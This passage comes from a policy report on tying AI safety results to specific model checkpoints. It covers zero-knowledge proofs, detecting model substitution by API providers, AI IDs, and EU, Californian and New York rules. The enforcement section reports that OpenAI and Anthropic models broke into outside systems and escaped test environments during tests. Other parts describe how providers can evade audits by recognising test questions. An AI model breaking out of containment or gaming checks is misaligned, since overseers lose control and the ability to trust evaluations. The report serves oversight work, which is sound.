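| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger model that uses only part of itself for each token | 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token | Yes |

At *Sable*'s rate, an exchange of 1,000 tokens with the 32-billion-parameter model would take roughly 15 to 25 seconds to prove, so a test with 150 such exchanges would take about an hour or less. Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement. FlashProve's figure also comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, and proving takes more computation for the long records that AI agents produce.

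The developer also has to commit to the weights in a form that the proof can use, which takes longer than an ordinary hash. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found that this took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. If the time kept rising in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day and a half, which is practical if the developer does it once per checkpoint.

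Some methods use less compute by checking only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the provider commits to a record of everything the model computed and then reveals selected parts. This takes milliseconds, but the provider has to reveal the weights used in those parts, so the method is less suitable for a developer that wants to protect its model.

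*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as prohibitively expensive and enclaves as the efficient alternative. The November figures weaken that judgement for short tests. Enclaves are still much cheaper for serving millions of customers, but they require trust in a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof relies instead on mathematics and correctly written software.

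### Checking a service from outside

Enclaves and proofs both need the provider's cooperation. Without it, a customer has to judge from the answers which model is running, and a provider that wants to save money can make that difficult. It can use a compressed copy of the advertised model, send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise test questions and send those to the advertised model.

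Cai and colleagues tried several ways to catch such a provider:

- They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed copies. Given 10,000 training examples for each version, the classifiers did no better than guessing.
- They asked models to identify themselves. The models usually named their family or developer but couldn't reliably give their size or precision, and a system prompt could make them claim to be something else.
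- They compared benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 per cent on a general-knowledge test and its compressed copy scored 77.84.
- They applied Model Equality Testing, the statistical comparison used in the audits of Llama hosts. When a compressed copy wrote 20 per cent of the answers, the test detected it about as often as it would raise a false alarm.

The probabilities that a model assigns to each word gave a stronger signal, because they are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But the customer needs a copy of the original model for comparison, which rules out closed models, and the provider has to supply the probabilities. Anthropic did not when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. Different hardware and software also changed the probabilities slightly, even when the model was the same.

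*API-TAIL* (2026), a later method, is better at detecting partial substitution. It looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any of its normal settings. On 26 honest services running one of two open-weight models, it raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, it caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. These results apply to providers that swap in a different model. A compressed copy of the advertised model is harder to detect.

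Legitimate changes can also produce false positives in these tests. *CertClaim* (2026), which examines services that write code, points out that existing methods compare a service with the claimed model in one fixed configuration. A provider that openly changes its configuration could therefore appear to have substituted another model.

An outside test is most useful when the evaluator has already examined the unnamed system, because the evaluator can keep that system's answers and later compare them with those of a public service. A close match would be evidence, but not proof, that the developer had released the tested system, since the provider could tune a new version to give the expected answers to questions it recognised.

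Organisations that depend on somebody else's model can make the comparison easier by keeping good records. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, advises them to use a fixed version of the model where possible, record which model answered each request, and repeat the audit when the provider announces a replacement or its identifying code changes. OpenAI, however, has marked its identifying code as deprecated, and Ristea and Mavroudis found that its newer programming interface doesn't return one.

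### IDs for AI systems

A person or business may encounter an AI system they did not choose, as when somebody's AI agent contacts a bank. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that such a system should carry an ID, much as an aircraft has a tail number linked to its maintenance history. The ID would contain a unique identifier and safety information, such as a system card, certifications and a record of past incidents.

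Each ID would cover roughly one chat session with one user. (Chan and colleagues call a session an "instance", although thousands of sessions can run on one running copy of a model.) In their sketch, the ID has one part for the system and another for the session. The system part changes when the underlying model changes, and a fine-tuned version gets its own system part, with a link to the original.

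Suppose a Tern agent asks a bank to make a large payment. The bank could look up the system part of the agent's ID, see that an auditor had tested that system for resistance to malicious instructions, and allow the payment. The ID wouldn't need to include the product's commercial name. If the agent later malfunctioned, the bank could report the session to the agent's operator, who could shut it down.

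For this to work, the bank has to know that nobody altered the ID in transit, that it came from the stated source, and that it belongs to this agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can help establish all three, but they can't ensure that the information is correct. Chan and colleagues noted that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. A genuine ID that linked to that card would have led to outdated information. Linking each test result to a particular system identifier would avoid this, as long as the developer changed the identifier with every new checkpoint.

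IDs could also let businesses or governments track what people do with their AI agents. People who run models on their own computers might not be able to get an ID easily. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended limited experiments, mainly where systems make large payments or contact people, and said that systems without IDs should still be able to use services.

*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each record lists the base model and version, the human operator and the resulting papers. The registry helps readers find all the papers associated with one system, but they would still need something like an attestation to know that the listed version did the work.

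### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment prevents a developer from changing its list of systems later, but doesn't show that the list was complete. If the developer uses 41 systems but commits to only 40, an auditor could draw at random from the list, test every system on it and publish valid proofs of the results without discovering that the omitted system is dangerous.

Attestation would help if the missing system were public, because a customer's software would detect that the system's hash was not on the list. Nobody outside the company runs that check on a system that only staff use, so an auditor would still need compute accounting to find it.

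A valid proof also doesn't show that the test measures safety. South and colleagues accept that their certificates are only as useful as the evaluations behind them.

Developers may also prepare for a check they know is coming. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a 2026 paper on weaknesses in cryptographic certification, proves that someone can construct a training set that passes a statistical comparison with the auditor's data. Secret questions make such preparation harder, which is a good reason to run tests in enclaves. But the public can't judge questions it hasn't seen, so evaluators should publish the ones they no longer use.

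## What laws and regulators require to be identified

Outside evaluators need a developer's cooperation to learn which system they are testing, but a regulator can sometimes compel the developer to identify it. How much the regulator learns depends on whether the law regulates systems, models or companies, what identifier it requires, and when it treats a changed model as new. Few laws require a developer to state which checkpoint and configuration produced a safety result, and under some laws a model's behaviour can change a great deal before the model counts as new.

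### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models they run on. Its most direct identification requirement is in the rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The provider must register the system in an EU database. Under *Annex VIII*, the registration must include the trade name and "any additional unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace the system. Annex V requires the same kind of reference in the declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system meets the Act's requirements.

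Suppose a recruitment company builds a hiring tool called TernHire on top of Tern 2. If two releases share the name "TernHire", the company needs to add something like "release 4.1" to distinguish them. The annexes don't require a particular format, such as a version number or a hash.

They also leave out the underlying model's name and version, which are not among the thirteen items in a provider's entry. When Tern's developer replaces the checkpoint in May, TernHire might start rejecting different applicants while its database entry stays the same.

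A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The new checkpoint might qualify, but the recruitment company would first have to notice that the model had changed.

Most of the database will be open to the public, but *Article 49* places entries for law enforcement, migration and border control in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. None of this applies yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

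### When a changed model counts as new

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

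To apply these duties, the European Commission has to decide what counts as one model. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities, as the start of the model's lifecycle. Everything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress, merge and distil models (train one on another's answers) in ways that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

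Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. This threshold never applies to the original developer, however much more training it does.

| Change to Tern 2 | Who makes it | New model under the guidelines? | What happens to old safety results |
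|---|---|---|---|
| Further training to flatter users less | The developer | No | Results on flattery need a new test |
| A 4-bit copy | The developer | No | Refusal rates need a new test |
| Fine-tuning with 1 per cent of the original computing power | A customer | No | Refusal rates need a new test |
| Further training with 40 per cent of the original computing power | Another company | Yes | Most tests need repeating |
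| A fresh large pre-training run | The developer | Yes | Most tests need repeating |

The last column is based on the evidence about how versions differ, not on the guidelines, and it doesn't match the previous column well. The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly changed what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them with fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original computing power. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. A company could therefore remove most of a model's refusals without becoming the provider of a new general-purpose model.

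The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What this means for a result on one checkpoint

The Commission treats the February checkpoint of Tern 2, the March release and the May replacement as one model. The developer might argue that its hacking test on the February checkpoint was therefore a test of "the model" and covers all three.

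The EU guidelines don't support the argument that one result can stand for a whole model family. They treat the versions as one model so that the provider's duties continue throughout the model's life. The provider has to assess risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The February result belongs in the model's records, but the developer still needs a reason to think it applies to the March and May checkpoints.

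A product name is also an unreliable guide to what the Commission counts as one model. Under the guidelines, if the developer trained Tern 2 further and sold the result as "Tern 3", both would apparently count as the same model. A model from a fresh pre-training run would count as new even if the developer kept the name "Tern 2".

A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and should be excluded from the systemic-risk group, but the Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exclude it. Safeguards count only as a way of managing the risk. A low score from a test with the classifiers switched on would therefore do little to support an exemption.

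### What developers must document

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Code covers versions in more detail than the guidelines do.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* asks for a unique identifier, such as "Llama 3.1-405B", and the names of the publicly available versions that the document covers. If the provider built the model by modifying an earlier one, it has to name that earlier model and, if there were several versions, the relevant version. The form also asks for evidence of authenticity "where available". This can be a hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or a web address if it runs the model as a service.

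A hash identifies a specific set of weights, but a developer can replace the model at a web address without changing the address. So the form identifies open-weight models well but gives weak evidence about closed models, which outsiders most need help identifying.

Businesses that build on a model should receive its name and list of versions without having to ask, but not the evidence of its authenticity. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can get more information, but only on request. The form has no field for safety results.

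Those go in a separate Model Report, which the Code requires for models with systemic risk. As set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces this part of the Code, the report must include:

- the versions on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ
- all relevant test results, with a comparison of scores across versions and settings
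- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the safety margin, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the system prompt, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

A developer that followed these rules carefully would give the AI Office most of what it needs to judge a proxy result. The Code's definition of a model expressly includes the most advanced versions, widely used versions, and advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer can't comply by describing only the version in its public app.

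The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer can provide such grounds. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before the changed model goes on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

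This could fail, for example, with Tern's May checkpoint. The developer trained it to flatter users less and might reasonably believe that this had no effect on serious risks, so it could release the checkpoint without updating the report. If the training had also weakened the model's refusals, the developer might not find out, because it saw no reason to test them.

The AI Office normally receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer submits an interim version. The public may see much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have to publish summaries only where this is needed to reduce risks, and some models are exempt from this requirement.

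### Relying on a similar model

The exempt models are those the Code calls "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each serious risk, the developer compares the two models in two stages.

The first requirement is a suitable reference model. The model must either have passed a full risk assessment and had its report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

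The developer then has to show three things about the other model:

1. It doesn't create a materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. It has no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

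Suppose Tern 2 has passed a full assessment, and Tern 2 Mini scores lower on both general knowledge and hacking. Mini could then qualify as similarly safe on cyberattack risk, and the developer wouldn't need independent evaluators to test it for that risk.

This proxy argument is stricter than the one OpenAI made for o1, because the developer has to measure both models and leave a safety margin for errors. The Code also defines "model" in such comparisons as a single version, so the developer can't compare Mini with Tern 2 in general. STREAM, by contrast, gives full credit for a developer's opinion that two versions perform alike.

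The tests cover only abilities, though. For tendencies and safeguards, the developer only has to be unaware of any dangerous difference between the models, and it is more likely to be unaware if it has never looked. Mini could be worse than Tern 2 at hacking but much more willing to help a hacker. A short refusal test on both models would close most of this gap, and a future version of the Code should require one.

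The reference model can also be a weak point, because a model from before the Code can serve as one without having passed the full assessment. If a reference model later proves unsuitable, the developer has six months to find another or complete the testing it skipped.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A law-firm article gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

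The European Commission sent two sets of requests under the EU AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

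At first the Commission didn't name any recipients. In September its spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models, but the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall order would have to identify those versions so that customers and cloud hosts knew which ones to remove.

By October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

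On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about these incidents, asking how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had submitted incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

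The Code requires an incident report to identify the model involved. But a regulator can have the right name in every report and still not know whether the list of incidents is complete. Even with legal powers, it has trouble establishing what all of a developer's models have done.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

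The answer may depend on which checkpoint was involved. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model. If Anthropic was testing it after release, the Commission could argue that the test was part of the life of a model already on the market. The same argument could cover an unreleased checkpoint from the same pre-training run. It would be much weaker for a model from a new run that nobody had sold, as Anthropic's unnamed "internal research test model" may have been. To decide, the Commission would need to know that model's training history as well as its name.

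In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

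### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

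SB 53 doesn't require a version identifier or a statement that the tested and released checkpoints are the same. OpenAI's original o1 system card might have met the law's requirements, even though it confused careful readers about which tests applied to the released model.

The law also leaves "substantially modified" undefined, but requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a change counts. Outsiders can check whether the developer followed its own rule, but two companies could treat the same change differently. For example, one might publish a new report after any training that affects refusals, while the other might wait for a large rise in capability.

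SB 53 also applies to models that are never released to the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries could cover a system like Anthropic's "Model 2". But the law doesn't require a separate entry for each internal model, so a developer might describe them as a group.

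California's SB 53 is most useful against vague claims where it bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose the developer of Tern 2 announces that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, based on the February checkpoint's score, which was far below the danger threshold. The announcement is probably reasonable, even though the company released a later checkpoint. It would be much harder to defend if the score had been just below the threshold and the company's engineers had warned that later training made the model better at hacking. The attorney general would need records showing which tests were run on which checkpoint, which is one reason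 for regulators to require developers to keep them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it broadly follows California's SB 53, but it generally gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of 15 days.

### One hiring audit, several employers

California legislators also introduced bills in 2025 on AI auditors (AB 1405) and independent AI assessment (SB 813). Such laws should specify what an audit report must identify. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows what can happen when the identifier is too weak.

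The law covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer then publishes a summary of the results, along with the tool's "distribution date".

The city's rules define the distribution date as the date the employer began using the tool, though the phrase sounds like a version's release date. If an employer adopted TernHire in January and the vendor replaced the model behind it in May, the distribution date would still be in January. An applicant in June couldn't tell from that date whether the audit covered the old model or the new one.

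One audit can serve several employers, because the auditor may combine their data. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a combined audit only if it contributed its own data, but one that has never used the tool can rely on other companies' data.

Combining employers' data can hide a problem at one of them, just as an average can hide one bad AI system. Suppose nine large employers each use TernHire to assess 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the tool selects half of each group. A tenth employer assesses 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selects 50 of the men but only 20 of the women. Women's selection rate is 40 per cent of men's at the tenth employer, but 99 per cent in the combined data.

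The difference might come from how the tenth employer configured the tool, or from who applied. Either way, that employer contributed its data and can publish the combined result. Here too, auditors could publish the worst result alongside the combined one.

### Vague claims as a matter of proof

Under US consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual advertising claim before making it. The company must have evidence that fits the claim, but it doesn't have to publish that evidence or name a checkpoint.

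The FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general text in independent testing, because the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing. In its 2025 order, the FTC prohibited Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence.

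Workado named its product but advertised a level of accuracy for ordinary writing that its model hadn't been built to achieve. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by testing a model's refusals in a chat window and advertising the result to businesses that use the model inside agents.

In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over claims about its software, which summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (a hallucination is a false statement produced by an AI model) of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them.

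To be 95 per cent confident in its claim that the true rate of severe errors was below one in 100,000, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors. If it had replaced the model partway through the test, it would also have had to justify combining the results from the two versions.

No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on a safety claim about an unnamed frontier model. The Workado and Pieces cases involved identifiable products with much narrower uses, but they suggest how a regulator might treat a claim such as "our models are safe against cipher attacks". It would ask which models an ordinary customer would take the claim to cover, then look for evidence on each. A developer that had tested only one checkpoint would have difficulty supporting the plural "models". Commercial secrecy would be a weak excuse for having no records, because the developer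 could show them to the regulator in confidence.

### The requirements compared

| Law or rule | What it regulates | Identifier required | Who sees it | When a change matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | An AI system | Trade name and an unambiguous reference | The public, with exceptions such as policing and migration | After a substantial modification |
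| AI Act and the Code's documentation form | A general-purpose model throughout its life | Unique name and list of public versions; a hash or web address where available | Authorities on request; businesses that build on the model see part of it | New model after a fresh large pre-training run, or after another company uses more than a third of the original computing power |
| The Code's Model Report | A model with systemic risk, including its versions | Description of the versions on the market or in use | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | When the case for acceptable risk no longer holds |
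| California's SB 53 | Frontier models and their developers | Release date, but no version identifier | The public; a state office receives summaries on internal use | After a "substantial" modification, which large developers define in their frameworks |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A hiring tool | The date the employer began using it | The public | No separate rule for new versions; a new audit is due each year |
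| FTC substantiation rule | An advertising claim | None, but the evidence has to fit the claim | The FTC, if it investigates | When the old evidence no longer supports the claim |
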